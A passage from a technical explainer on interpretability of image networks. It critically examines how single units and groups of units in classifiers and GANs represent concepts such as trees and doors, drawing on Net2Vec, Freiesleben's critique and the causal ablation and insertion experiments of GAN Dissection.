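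Even if single units have a special status, one unit may not be enough to represent a concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared the best single unit for a concept with a weighted combination of all units in the layer. They worked mainly with AlexNet, an image classifier, and used 682 concepts with labelled pixels from the Broden collection. For each concept, they thresholded the units' activity as in dissection, learned a weight for every unit on one set of images, and measured how well the weighted sum outlined the concept on another set.

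On average, the weighted combination clearly outperformed the best single unit. In the last convolutional layer, it did at least as well for 76% of the concepts. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with too few images to learn the weights properly. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of units, the combination outlined objects best with about 16 of the 256 units, parts and materials with 8, and colours with 128. Detecting whether a concept appeared anywhere in the image took up to 50 units for most types of concept.

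Fong and Vedaldi also found the pattern seen in unit 314. In many images that contained a dog, the best single unit for dogs never exceeded its threshold, so it outlined nothing. Researchers usually display the images that activate a unit most, so readers don't see these misses. Fong and Vedaldi proposed showing examples from the whole range of scores instead. For single units, the weaker examples were hard to interpret.

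One unit can also serve several concepts. In AlexNet, unit 66 of the last convolutional layer outlined the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. One could call it a unit for farm-animal torsos, but Broden does not include that concept. In the first layer, about 15% of the units were each the best available unit for at least 20 concepts. Dissection does not show this sharing because it keeps only the highest-scoring label for each unit.

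The generators show signs of both patterns. One layer has 65 units that match sofas, and one unit appears to represent both sofas and ceilings. The overlap score (IoU) can still help in choosing units. In the last layer that Fong and Vedaldi studied, units with a higher IoU for a concept also tended to receive a larger weight in the combination of units used to locate it, and this correlation was statistically significant for 82% of the concepts. This supports using IoU to select a group of units, as later experiments on generators do, though the weights measure how much a unit helps to locate the concept, not how the network uses the unit.

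### Freiesleben's criticism

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben considers the evidence that single units represent concepts weak. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or changing it affects what the network does with the concept.

He argues that Network Dissection barely meets the first condition. Bau and colleagues gave no reason for setting the IoU cutoff as low as 0.04, and even the best units they displayed in 2017 reached only about 0.30. In ResNet, the classifier with the most matched concepts, only about a quarter of the concepts had any matching unit, while "airplane" had up to 37. He also argues that matching provides no evidence that the second condition is met.

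The low scores are weaker evidence against the labels than they appear. Freiesleben reads an IoU of 0.30 as a 30% match, but when two regions of equal size have that IoU, 46% of each region overlaps the other. The 2017 rule also limited each unit's mask to 0.5% of all locations, which keeps the score for a large object low even when the unit follows the object closely. Segmentation errors don't explain these low scores, because people labelled the Broden images.

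By chance, a mask that covers 0.5% of the image would score at most about 0.005, and the cutoff of 0.04 is eight times as high. But the cutoff does not exclude units that overlap an object only because both are usually in the same part of the picture. In 2017, Bau and colleagues tried other cutoffs and found that these changed the number of matched units but not the ranking of the networks. This supports their comparisons between networks more than it supports the label on any particular unit.

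His point about the 37 airplane units is harder to answer. It agrees with Fong and Vedaldi's findings, and it is a reason not to speak of "the" airplane unit or "the" tree unit. The 37 labels may still be correct, because each unit may be active mainly on airplanes.

The objection about function also holds, and better masks or a better score would not answer it. Freiesleben aims it mainly at classifiers. He expects generative models to be more promising because he thinks producing an image requires a richer set of concepts than classifying one. He calls the 2018 work on generators "a strong step in the right direction" because it tests what happens when the units change.

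## How the causal effect of units is measured

Finding out whether units affect an image requires changing them and generating the image again. In 2018, Bau and colleagues did this by forcing a set of units off, forcing the same set on, and using the segmentation model to measure how much of the concept appeared in each case. The difference between the two amounts is the average causal effect (ACE). They also designed a search for the set of units with the highest ACE, because objects tend to depend on more than one unit.

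### Ablation and insertion

Let U be the chosen units and P the chosen locations on the layer's grid. The layer's output has two parts: the values of the units in U at the locations in P, and everything else. The later layers, f, generate an image from both parts.

```
normal image      x   = f(values of U at P, everything else)
after ablation    x_a = f(0, everything else)
after insertion   x_i = f(k, everything else)
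```

All three images come from the same random vector z, so everything that isn't forced has the same values in each. Forcing a unit breaks its link with z, so z can no longer be a common cause of the unit's value and what appears in the image. If the image changes, the forced units caused the change.

Ablating units in a generator leaves its weights unchanged and requires no retraining, only running the later layers once more. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020) use "ablation" differently in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, to mean removing part of a model and retraining the rest, which they call impractical because of the computation it needs.

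For each concept, the insertion value k is a list with one number per unit. For doors, Bau and colleagues averaged each unit's values over the locations where a door appears, weighting each location by how much of it the door covers. Suppose a door covers all of one location, half of a second and none of a third, and a unit has the values 6, 4 and 1 there. The unit's number in k for doors is (1 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 + 0 × 1) / 1.5, or about 5.3. Setting all the units at a location to k tends to produce the concept there. Bau and colleagues then searched for a small subset of units that has a similar effect.

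### The average causal effect

Statisticians define the ACE for any cause that can be on or off. In the notation that Moraffah and colleagues use, do(x = 1) means that someone sets x to 1, as opposed to finding it at 1:

ACE = average of y under do(x = 1) − average of y under do(x = 0)

For a generator, x is the state of the units in U, and y is the amount of the concept c in the image:

ACE(U, c) = average of s_c(x_i) − average of s_c(x_a)

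Here s_c is the segmentation model's mask for the concept, and the averages are over random vectors and locations. Without the do operator, the formula would measure association, as matching does, by comparing places where the units happen to be active with places where they happen to be inactive.

A rare concept has a small ACE even if the units control it completely. Bau and colleagues therefore divided the mask by the concept's average amount in normal images. If trees cover 20% of the area and a set of units changes that by 10 percentage points, the normalised ACE is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks*, a two-page summary of the same work by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, gives the formula without this division, so an ACE is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is.

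Adding and subtracting the normal amount splits the ACE into two effects:

ACE = [average of s_c(x_i) − average of s_c(x)] + [average of s_c(x) − average of s_c(x_a)]

The first bracket is the gain from insertion and the second is the loss from ablation. In the following example, trees normally cover 20% of the area, and three sets of units have the same ACE.

| Set of units | Trees after insertion | Trees after ablation | Gain | Loss | ACE |
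|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Second | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Third | 30% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first set can only add trees, and the second can only remove them. Bau and colleagues wrote that units cause an object if it appears after insertion and disappears after ablation. Their definition requires both effects, but a high ACE can come from just one.

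The two effects are still on different scales after normalisation. The loss can be at most 1, when the concept disappears completely. If the concept normally covers a share p of the area, the gain can in principle reach (1 − p)/p, which is 4 for a concept that covers 20% and 99 for one that covers 1%. The ACE of a rare concept can therefore consist almost entirely of gain.

Some published ACE values measure only the effect of ablation or only the effect of insertion. In their experiments on conference rooms, Bau and colleagues report the ACE as the portion of an object's pixels that ablation removes. In their chart for doors, the ACE is the effect of insertion alone.

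### A toy generator

A made-up generator with three units shows how much the ACE can differ from the overlap score. Its random vector specifies a tree in 20% of places. Units a and b are on in exactly those places, and unit c is on everywhere. The later layers draw a tree wherever b and c are both on, whether or not a is on.

| Unit | IoU with trees | Trees after insertion | Trees after ablation | Gain | Loss | ACE | Normalised ACE |
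|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| c | 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Units a and b both match trees perfectly. Forcing unit a on or off has no effect, but forcing unit b on puts trees everywhere, and forcing it off removes them all.

Unit c has a low IoU because it is active in four treeless places for every place with a tree. Its mask matches the tree mask on only 20% of the area. It would therefore fail the 2018 method's accuracy condition and get no tree label, but the generator cannot generate a tree without unit c.

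The ACE of c for trees measures only c's effect on trees. The later layers might also need c for buildings and sky. Switching it off would then erase the whole picture, which would still count as a complete loss of trees. To show that c controls trees, one would also have to measure its effect on other concepts and check that the rest of the image stays the same.

Now suppose the later layers draw a tree where a or b is on, and ignore c.

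| Units forced | Trees after insertion | Trees after ablation | Gain | Loss | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 100% | 20% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| b alone | 100% | 20% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| a and b | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Suppose units a and b are on in the same places, and either is enough to produce the trees in an image. Ablating only one changes nothing because the other is still on, so someone who ablated the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ablating both removes every tree. The effect of a set therefore need not equal the sum of the effects of its members, and one has to test sets as well as single units.

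### Searching for a set of units

Testing every set is impossible. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of 20. Bau and colleagues replaced the choice between sets with a problem that a computer can solve in small steps. They gave each unit a weight α between 0 and 1, which determines how strongly the intervention acts on it. If r is the unit's normal value at a location, the forced values are

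```
partial ablation    (1 − α) × r
partial insertion   α × k + (1 − α) × r
```

A weight of 0 leaves the unit unchanged, and a weight of 1 gives a full ablation or insertion. For a unit with r = 2, k = 6 and a weight of α = 0.25, partial ablation gives 1.5 and partial insertion gives 3. Both interventions use the same weight, so the search cannot select one group of units for removing trees and another for adding them.

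The search looks for the weights that make the following quantity, the loss function, as small as possible:

−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖

Here ‖α‖ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets its importance. The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second penalises large weights. At each step the program samples random vectors and locations and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss function. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and resets any weight that has left the range from 0 to 1. A mask of zeros and ones cannot show the effect of small changes, so the segmentation model has to supply a graded score for each pixel during the search.

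Bau and colleagues added the penalty because they wanted a minimal set of units. An L2 penalty discourages large weights but does not favour using fewer units. Suppose two units are interchangeable, so a weight of 1 on one unit has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on each. The norm is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the effect is spread over both units.

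The search starts by giving each unit a weight equal to its IoU with the concept divided by the highest IoU of any unit in the layer. The best tree unit in layer4 of the church generator has an IoU of 0.32, so its weight starts at 1, and a unit with an IoU of 0.16 would start at 0.5.

In the toy generator, the weights of a, b and c would start at 1, 1 and 0.2. Under the first rule, where trees need b and c, lowering the weight of a to 0 leaves the ACE unchanged and reduces the norm from 1.43 to 1.02. The search would therefore drop a, the matched unit with no effect. It would also drop c, because forcing b alone gives the highest possible ACE. The search can therefore leave out a unit that is necessary for the object.

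Starting both units at full weight helps under the second rule, where a and b can replace each other, because the first ablation already removes the trees. If both weights started at 0, partly switching off a while b stayed on would not affect the trees, so ablation would not lead the search to raise either weight.

Starting from IoU also means the causal ranking is not independent of the matching. The search improves the weights step by step and can settle on a solution near its starting point. If the final ranking resembles the IoU ranking, some of the resemblance may come from the starting weights. Repeating the search from equal or random weights would show how much of it does.

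Random sampling works poorly for rare objects. If doors cover 1% of a set of church images, 100 random locations include about one door, and many of the others lie on sky, grass or trees, where a door will not appear. Bau and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of two kinds of location during the search. In half, the concept is present, so ablation might remove it. In the other half, it is absent but would appear if all units were set to k, so setting only some of them to k might be enough to make it appear.

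This makes the search more efficient, but it changes what the search optimises. Locations where insertion always fails do not count against a set of units, and the loss from ablation has much more influence than in a random sample. For the final measurement, Bau and colleagues went back to uniform sampling. They ablated the units across the whole image and inserted them at single locations drawn at random.

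The search gives every unit a weight but does not set a cutoff for which units to include. Bau and colleagues kept the 20 units with the largest weights and set the other weights to 0. They used 20 for every concept and generator so that the results would be comparable. This number is about 4% of a layer of 512 units, and it does not measure how many units a concept depends on. For each concept, they used the same 20 units in every image from a given generator.

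### What counts as off

Turning a unit off by setting it to zero can give it a value it never otherwise has. Unit c in the toy generator is always on, so ablating it puts the generator into a state that never occurs in normal use. The ablation does cause a loss of trees, but c does not explain why normal images have trees in some places and not in others.

A different baseline avoids this. Moraffah and colleagues describe a method by Chattopadhyay and colleagues that compares the result of forcing a unit to some value with the average result over all the values the unit might take. If those are the values from normal use, c has an effect of 0 under the first rule, because it always has the same value. Forcing b on has an effect of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and forcing a on still has none. This baseline finds units whose variation matters, while ablation to zero also finds units that the generator always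 needs.

Progressive GAN's leaky ReLU allows values slightly below zero, so ablating a unit raises its value wherever it is normally negative. Inserting large values can also weaken the other units at the same location, through pixelwise normalisation.

The choice of replacement value also affects results in other kinds of network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a new form of ablation and uses it to look for circuits, small parts of a network that can perform a task without the rest. The new form produced smaller circuits with fewer errors than earlier forms did, and was better at identifying the components involved in recalling facts. An ACE therefore depends on both the set of units and the two values researchers forced on those units.

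### The segmentation model selects and judges

The 2018 procedure uses the segmentation model at every stage. The model's masks determine the IoU scores from which the search starts, the locations that the search samples and the averages that make up k. The model also scores the images at each step of the search and measures the final effect. An error in the model can therefore cause the search to select the wrong units and also hide the mistake when their effect is measured.

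If the model mistakes bright rectangles on a wall for windows, the search will favour units that draw any such rectangle, including paintings and mirrors. Ablating these units will remove the rectangles, and the model will no longer detect windows. Testing on new images will not expose the error, because the model will make the same error on them.

If the segmentation model finds only 70% of all tree pixels, both before and after the intervention, the missing share cancels out of the normalised ACE. False positives cancel only in part. Suppose trees cover 20% of the area and the model also labels another 5%, such as a hedge, as trees. If ablation removes every tree but leaves the hedge, the measured area falls from 25% to 5%, a loss of 80%, although the true loss is 100%.

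Errors that depend on the intervention are more serious because they do not cancel. Forcing units can produce unrealistic images, on which the model is unreliable. If ablation turns a tree into a green smear that the model no longer recognises as a tree, the tree counts as removed. The search could even favour units with this effect, since a smear lowers the tree score as much as a clean removal does.

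One segmentation model could select the units, and a second, trained on different photographs, could measure the effect of intervening on them. The two models might still share some errors, but the result would no longer depend on a single model. People could also compare a sample of images before and after the intervention, which would reveal smears and damage to other objects.

In their 2020 work on a scene classifier, Bau and colleagues ranked units by how much removing each one reduced the classifier's accuracy on one set of photographs. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on accuracy on another set. This test was more independent than the ones for GANs because it relied on the photographs' scene labels and did not need a segmentation model. Generated images have no such labels.

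### What an average can hide

An average loss of 50% could mean that every tree shrinks by half, or that half of the images lose all their trees and the other half lose none. Someone who wants to edit a particular image needs to know which is true. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If forcing a set of units on adds trees to some images and removes as many from others, the average gain is 0 even though the units affect every image.

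As with IoU, images with large objects count for more. Suppose one image has 9,000 tree pixels and nine others have 100 each. If ablation removes every tree pixel from the first image and leaves the others unchanged, it removes 91% of all tree pixels but affects only one image in ten.

A generator can produce the normal image, the ablated image and the inserted image from the same random vector, so researchers can measure the effect on each image and report how it varies, rather than relying on the average. Medical trials have to compare groups because a patient cannot both receive a drug and go without it at the same time. Bau and colleagues partly reported this variation in their door experiments, where they gave the effect of insertion separately for different surroundings.

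### Several sets can do equally well

A high ACE shows that a set of units has an effect, but other sets may have the same effect. If the later layers of the toy generator needed both a and b to draw a tree, ablating a, b or both would remove exactly the same trees, so the loss would not favor any of these sets.

In layer4 of the living room generator, 65 units match sofas, so any set of 20 leaves out at least 45 of them. Some of those left out may have the same effect as units in the set, so the choice of the top 20 can depend on the starting weights, the penalty and the random samples. The top 20 may therefore not include every unit that helps draw sofas.

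Running the search several times from different starting weights would help identify units with an essential role. The best candidates would be the units that appear in every result. If different sets had similar effects, that would be evidence that the generator can produce the object in more than one way.

### Back to choosing units by overlap

In 2020 Bau and colleagues chose the generator's units by IoU instead of by the search. In layer4 of the church generator, they used the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees to remove trees, and the 20 with the highest IoU for doors to add doors. For insertion, they replaced k with each unit's own threshold from the 2020 matching rule. Their painting program, which lets a user add or erase objects with a brush, also uses the 20 units with the highest IoU for each concept.

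They reported the effect of ablation as the fall in tree pixels and the effect of insertion as the number of new door pixels, and did not combine the two into an ACE.

Choosing units by IoU is simpler than the search and tests matching more directly. The search selects units by the effects of interventions, so a strong effect afterwards is partly a result of the selection. Selecting by IoU alone avoids this, so the result shows how well matching predicts a strong effect. The segmentation model is still used both to select the units, because its masks determine the IoU, and to measure the effect, by counting tree and door pixels afterwards.

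Choosing units by IoU can include units that do nothing and miss units that matter. In the toy generator where trees need b and c, the two units with the highest IoU are a and b. Ablating them together removes every tree, so both seem to matter, although a contributes nothing. Ablating b alone would reveal this. Unit c would not be chosen. Ablating a set of 20 matched units therefore measures the effect of the whole set, but doesn't show how many of the 20 produced it.

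## Removing objects by switching units off

In 2020 Bau and colleagues switched off units chosen only by their overlap with trees, and more than half of the tree area disappeared. In 2018 they had tried to remove other objects by switching off units found by the causal search, and some largely vanished while others only shrank.

### Trees in front of churches

In the tree experiment, Bau and colleagues ranked the units in layer4 of the church generator by their IoU with trees, then ablated larger and larger groups from the top of the list. As the groups grew, the images contained fewer and smaller trees. Ablating the top 20 units reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 random images.

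If all 20 units had merely accompanied the trees, ablating them would have changed nothing. At least some of them therefore affect trees.

The 53.3% is reported without a comparison figure for ablating 20 random units, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to the matching. A random group would contain on average fewer than one of the top 20 tree units. In a separate experiment on visual defects, Bau and colleagues found that ablating 20 random units left the FID almost unchanged. Random ablation is therefore unlikely to badly damage the images, but the FID does not measure how many trees are removed.

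According to Bau and colleagues, the buildings did not change and the images looked about as realistic as before. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, walls and windows appeared. This complicates any count of side effects, because the visible area of a building should grow when the tree in front of it disappears. An unchanged total of building pixels would therefore mean that parts of buildings had vanished elsewhere. A fair count would include only the pixels that showed a building before the ablation.

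In his thesis, Bau compares the experiment to a story the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told about a man who loses the brain cells that respond to his mother. The man can no longer describe her, but he still talks about the red dress she wore. Switching off the church generator's tree units likewise leaves the buildings in the image. But the man forgets his mother completely, whereas the generator still produces nearly half of its tree pixels.

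Bau and colleagues took the walls behind the trees as a sign that the generator computes more detail than the finished image needs. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that layer4 already held enough information for a plausible wall, since the later layers produced these walls from the 492 unchanged units. The later layers may have created the bricks and window frames only after the ablation, by extending the visible church into the gap. One could test this by checking whether units in the later layers that match windows are active at the tree's location while the tree is still in the image.

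### Choosing units by overlap or by effect

A comparison in the 2018 paper bears on how well IoU identifies which units to switch off. Bau and colleagues removed trees from a church generator's images using either the units with the highest IoU for trees or units that the search had chosen for a high ACE. They plotted the causal effect against the number of units ablated, but the text gives no numbers for the two curves. A blogger, larry-11 (2020), in *GAN DISSECTION ICLR19 精读*, reads the plot as showing a larger effect for the ACE units.

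That would be the expected result, because the search selects units by their effect on the image. It would mean that some units with a high IoU contribute little, or that some with a lower IoU contribute more. However, the search was not certain to do better, because it scores sets on adding trees as well as removing them, and a set that is good at both may not be the best at removal.

A small gap between the curves would be only weak evidence for matching, because the search starts from the IoU scores. The 53.3% also cannot be placed on the 2018 curve for IoU, because the two papers use different rules for when a unit counts as active, so their top 20 units may differ.

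A test of single units would be more informative. One could ablate each of the 512 units alone, rank them by the loss of tree pixels, and compare this ranking with the ranking by IoU. To detect units that can replace each other, one would also have to ablate each unit together with a group of other tree units. A unit with a high IoU and no effect in either case would match trees without helping to generate them.

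### Conference rooms and bedrooms

Bau and colleagues ran the causal search on a generator of conference rooms, separately for people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs. For each class, they switched off the 20 units that the search found and measured the share of that class's pixels that disappeared over 1,000 random images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. The tables and chairs became smaller and less dense, but rarely went away.

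The search had selected these units for their strong measured effect on tables, so poor matching does not explain why the tables remained after the units were switched off. The limit of 20 units may be part of the reason, because ablating 20 units will remove less of an object that depends on 60 units than of one that depends on 15.

Bau and colleagues then switched off 20 window units in generators for five kinds of scene, searching for the units separately in each generator. Windows had been easy to remove from conference rooms but were harder to remove elsewhere. In bedrooms, they were as difficult to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows became smaller or fewer, and in others similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced them.

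The paintings show a weakness in measuring removal by pixels. A window that turns into a painting counts as completely removed because the segmentation model no longer labels it as a window, even though the wall isn't bare. The ablation seems to have removed what distinguishes a window from a painting, while other units still specified a framed rectangle at that place on the wall.

All these results concern common objects. Bau and colleagues started from the dominant classes in each set of images, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare ones.

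### Why some objects stay

Bau and colleagues suggested that an object is hard to remove when the generator has not learned to produce the scene without it. Chairs define a conference room, so the generator cannot leave them out. They added that modern building codes require windows in bedrooms, and the generator seems to have learned to include them.

The generator learns from photographs, though, and a photograph taken with the window behind the camera shows a bedroom without one. This explanation therefore depends on how many of the training photographs show a window. The segmentation model could count those photographs, and also the ones that show chairs, tables, people and curtains. The counts would show whether the objects that are hard to remove are the ones that appear in nearly every photograph.

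The rival explanation is that other units also produce the object. The kitchen generator can produce large windows while its window unit 314 is inactive, and the living room generator has 65 units that match sofas. This explanation also fits a 2019 abstract in which Bau and colleagues wrote, about the conference-room result, that not every object has "a simple causal encoding".

The rival explanation must be true in one sense, because the later layers receive only the output of layer4. If chairs survive when 20 of its units are set to zero, the later layers must be producing them from the other 492 units, or by default whatever layer4 contains. It is unclear what kind of information those 492 units carry. They may carry a signal for chairs in particular, which the search left out because it stops at 20 units. Or the generator may have "no choice" about chairs, in the sense that the 492 units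 carry only a general signal for a conference room and the later layers add chairs because the training photographs nearly always had them.

Ablating more units, say 40, 80 and then 160 in order of their effect on chairs, would help to distinguish the two possibilities. If the chairs disappear while the walls, table and carpet remain, the generator had a separate signal for chairs that was spread over many units. If the chairs disappear only when the rest of the room degrades too, the signal for chairs was tied to the signal for the room.

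In 2015 Radford and colleagues removed 200 units from a generator of bedrooms, and other objects replaced most of the windows. Windows in that generator could therefore be removed, although 20 units later proved too few for bedrooms. The generator was a smaller and earlier type of GAN, so removing units might affect windows differently in a Progressive GAN.

The church trees also fit the rival explanation better. A church can stand without trees, so a church generator should be able to leave them out, yet nearly half of the tree pixels remained after 20 units were switched off. This is not conclusive, since those units were chosen by IoU and the causal search might have found a set that removed more.

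A test that takes more compute would be to train two generators on conference rooms, one on ordinary photographs and the other on a collection in which half of the rooms have no chairs. If chairs are hard to remove because the ordinary photographs include too few rooms without them, switching off 20 units should remove them much more easily from the second generator's images. If they are equally hard to remove from both generators' images, the way the generator spreads an object over its units matters more than how often the object appears in the photographs.

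### Why zero is not neutral

All the experiments above switch a unit off by setting its output to zero, although the unit may never output zero in normal use. In his thesis, Bau defines the general operation as replacing a unit's output with a given value, and mentions zero as an example.

Suppose a unit has the value 5 in the 20% of places where a tree will appear and the value 1 everywhere else. The later layers draw a tree if the value is above 3 and ordinary background if it is between 0.5 and 3. If it is below 0.5, which never happens in normal use, they produce a grey smear. The table shows the effect of replacing the unit's value throughout the image.

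| Replacement | Forced value | Tree area afterwards | Rest of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0% | grey smear |
| The unit's mean | 1.8 | 0% | background |
| Value at the same place in a random image | 5 in 20% of cases, otherwise 1 | 20% | background |
| Value from a place without a tree | 1 | 0% | background |

Switching off every unit would remove all the trees, but only by ruining the image, and a count of tree pixels would not show that damage. The ablated church images still looked realistic, so ablation did not ruin them, but milder damage could still account for some of the lost tree pixels.

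Mean ablation sets the unit to its average value over many images. The average is closer to the unit's normal values than zero is, but the unit may never take that value. Here the unit is always at 1 or 5, and its mean is 1.8. If the later layers drew trees in proportion to the unit's value instead of using a cutoff, mean ablation would put faint trees over the whole image and leave the average amount of tree unchanged.

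A value taken from another image is one that the unit takes in normal use, but the result depends on which image is chosen. With a random image, four fifths of the original trees disappear, but new trees appear in a fifth of the places that had none. The share of places with trees stays at 20%, so a count over the whole image would suggest that the unit has no effect, although it controls every tree. To see the effect, one has to count the places that had trees before separately, or take the value from a place without a tree. The last row uses a value from a place without a tree, and it comes closest to showing what the generator would have drawn if this unit had not signalled a tree.

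Any replacement value may create a combination that never occurs in normal use, because the other units stay unchanged. For example, 20 units may have values typical of a place without trees while the other 492 still have values typical of a tree. Taking all 512 values from the other image would avoid this problem, but the experiment would no longer isolate the effect of the 20 units.

Because this generator uses pixelwise normalisation, setting a unit to zero before that step scales up the other units at the same location. Suppose four units at one location have the values 6, 2, 2 and 2. Normalisation divides them by their root mean square, 3.46, which turns the three smaller values into 0.58. If the first unit is set to zero beforehand, the root mean square falls to 1.73 and the other three become 1.15, twice as large. In a real layer the change would usually be smaller. If the 20 tree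 units made up a fifth of the sum of squares at a location, zeroing them would scale up every other unit there by 12%.

Ablating tree units can also increase the activations of units for walls and windows. This increase may partly explain why the building that appears behind a removed tree is clear. Replacing the tree units' values with values from a place without trees would also change the root mean square, but the result would be closer to what the later layers normally receive.

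Setting the tree units to zero in the church experiment could have removed more or fewer tree pixels than a more natural value would. If a unit is normally slightly negative in treeless places, zero is a little too high, and a more natural value might remove more than 53.3% of the tree pixels. If a unit is normally well above zero, part of the loss may come from pushing the generator into an unfamiliar state. Repeating the ablation with the mean and with values from treeless places would show how much the 53.3% figure depends on using zero.

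### What a partial removal shows about necessity

The generator can still draw trees without the 20 units, but it may need them to draw particular trees. The 53.3% is an estimate of how much of the tree area depends on the units in this way, measured by setting them to zero while every other unit in layer4 keeps its normal value.

The group may still contribute to the other 46.7%. Some of the surviving trees may come from other units alone. For others, the group and the units outside it may each carry enough signal to draw the tree, so ablating the group alone would not reveal its part.

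One could separate these cases by ablating the remaining tree units instead of the top 20. If a tree survives each ablation separately but disappears when both groups are ablated together, either group is enough to produce it. If it survives ablation of the top 20 but not of the remaining units, it depends on the remaining units.

Tables survive in the conference rooms, so the generator can draw them without the 20 units, but those units may still play a large part in drawing tables when they are left on. The near-complete loss of people, curtains and windows is much stronger evidence that the generator needs the units that were switched off, though units outside the group may be just as necessary.

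## Adding objects by switching units on

Ablation can only affect objects that the generator would already draw. Insertion tests whether units can also produce an object where there is none. Bau and colleagues tried this mainly with doors in the church generator. Each insertion set only 20 of the 32,768 numbers in layer4. This produced a complete door at some locations, but at most locations nothing appeared.

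### Which value counts as on

Zero is a natural value for switching a unit off, but no value is as obvious for switching one on. In 2018, Bau and colleagues used each unit's mean activation at doors. In 2020, Bau and colleagues instead used the unit's top 1% activation threshold, the same one used to match it to a concept.

The 2018 rule uses a mean that depends on the concept, while the 2020 rule uses a threshold that is the same for every concept. Suppose a unit averages 3 where there is a door and 9 where there is a window, and exceeds 10 at 1% of pixels. To add a door, the 2018 rule sets the unit to 3, but the 2020 rule sets it to 10, which is more typical of a window. Choosing units by their IoU with doors makes such cases less likely but does not rule them out.

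Both rules keep each unit within its normal range, but the combination of values can still be one that the generator doesn't normally produce. If one unit has the value 8 at wooden doors and 0 at glass doors, and another has the reverse, their means over an equal mix of doors are both 4, a combination that occurs at neither kind of door. An insertion could therefore fail because the values were wrong, even if the units were right.

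### Walls, windows, trees and sky

In 2018, Bau and colleagues used the causal search to choose the 20 units. Switching these units on added doors to five buildings, and the doors differed in orientation, size, material and style. Their project page contrasts a heavy door on a big stone wall with a small curtain door on a hut. The units were forced to the same values each time, so they cannot determine these details by themselves, and the later layers must derive them from the other units.

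In 2020, Bau and colleagues switched on units chosen by IoU to try to add doors at each of the 64 locations in 10,000 random images, a total of 640,000 insertions. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or the sky.

The 2018 results show the same pattern with a different method of choosing units and different inserted values, so the dependence on context is unlikely to come from one particular choice of units or values. Position in the image is also an unlikely cause, because the later layers apply the same weights everywhere. Apart from effects at the edges of the grid, the difference must come from the values of the other units at or near the chosen location.

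Adding doors at windows may succeed partly because little has to change. A window is already a framed opening in a wall, and lengthening it could be enough for the segmentation model to label it a door. The model might also miss a door in the sky, because it was trained on photographs in which doors are on buildings. But in a related experiment, Bau and colleagues separated insertions that made a change visible to people from those that did not, so the failures are not only due to labelling errors.

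### Some new doors are old doors made larger

An insertion can also add door pixels by enlarging an existing door, as in an example Bau and colleagues showed in 2018. A door that grows from 20×40 to 30×60 pixels gains 1,000 pixels, as many as a new 25×40 door would add. Only the new door would show that the units can create a door where there was none.

The effect on buildings therefore mixes new doors with enlarged ones. Counting connected door regions before and after each insertion, or leaving out locations close to an existing door, would help separate the two and give a better estimate of how often the units are sufficient to produce a new door. The main contrast would remain with either method, since many of the example images show new doors on bare walls.

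### Following the change through the later layers

To see what happens when an insertion fails, Bau and colleagues forced the 20 door units on at a sample of single locations and compared every later layer with its normal state. They divided the change in each unit by that unit's mean absolute value, so that units with large and small values would count equally. For example, a change of 0.5 in a unit whose mean absolute value is 2 counts as 0.25. They then averaged the results across each layer.

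The small change at layer4 grew through the following layers and peaked at layer12. It was larger where a door became visible.

Some of this growth would occur in any convolutional network, whether or not it drew a door. Layer5 has a 16×16 grid, so one layer4 location becomes a 2×2 block of cells, which a 3×3 convolution spreads to 4×4, and all 512 units can change in those 16 cells. The intervention sets 0.06% of the values in layer4 but can alter about 6% of those in layer5. The rising average may therefore reflect the change spreading rather than a door signal becoming stronger.

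The difference between locations is more informative, but at layer14 it is almost guaranteed, because that layer is one step from the finished image and a visible door requires a large change there. The more important questions are how early the successful and failed insertions separate, and which units differ between them. The plot shows only the size of the change, not which units are responsible.

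Forcing the door units to the same value can change them by different amounts in different places. If they are normally lower in the sky than on a wall, the change is larger in the sky. If the effect in the later layers is still weaker in the sky, that would be even stronger evidence that those layers treat the two places differently.

### Why no door appears in the sky

In 2018 Bau and colleagues wrote that later layers could "veto" a door inserted at layer4. They left open why a door cannot appear in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal. The sky units could block the door, but the door could also fail to appear without being suppressed, because it lacks something that only a wall provides.

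Suppose a location in the sky has its sky units on and its wall units off. Two simple rules give the same result when only the door units are switched on, but different results when other units are changed too.

| Intervention at a location in the sky | If doors need wall units | If sky units block doors |
|---|---|---|
| Door units on | no door | no door |
| Door units on, sky units off | no door | door |
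| Door units on, wall units on | door | no door |

A real generator could follow both rules to some degree, and neighbouring locations may matter too. Some later evidence about the neighbours comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, in which Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) generated an image from all the units in a single patch of a layer, with the values elsewhere set to zero. From layer4 of Progressive GAN onwards, the patch usually produced the same object as it did in the full image.

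This suggests that a door does not need a wall next to it if all 512 units at its own location have suitable values. The 20 door units may fail in the sky because the other 492 units there still have values typical of sky. But neighbours full of sky might also interfere with the door in a way that neighbours set to zero do not. Copying the values of all 512 units from a door patch into the sky would test this.

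### Changing the rule instead of the units

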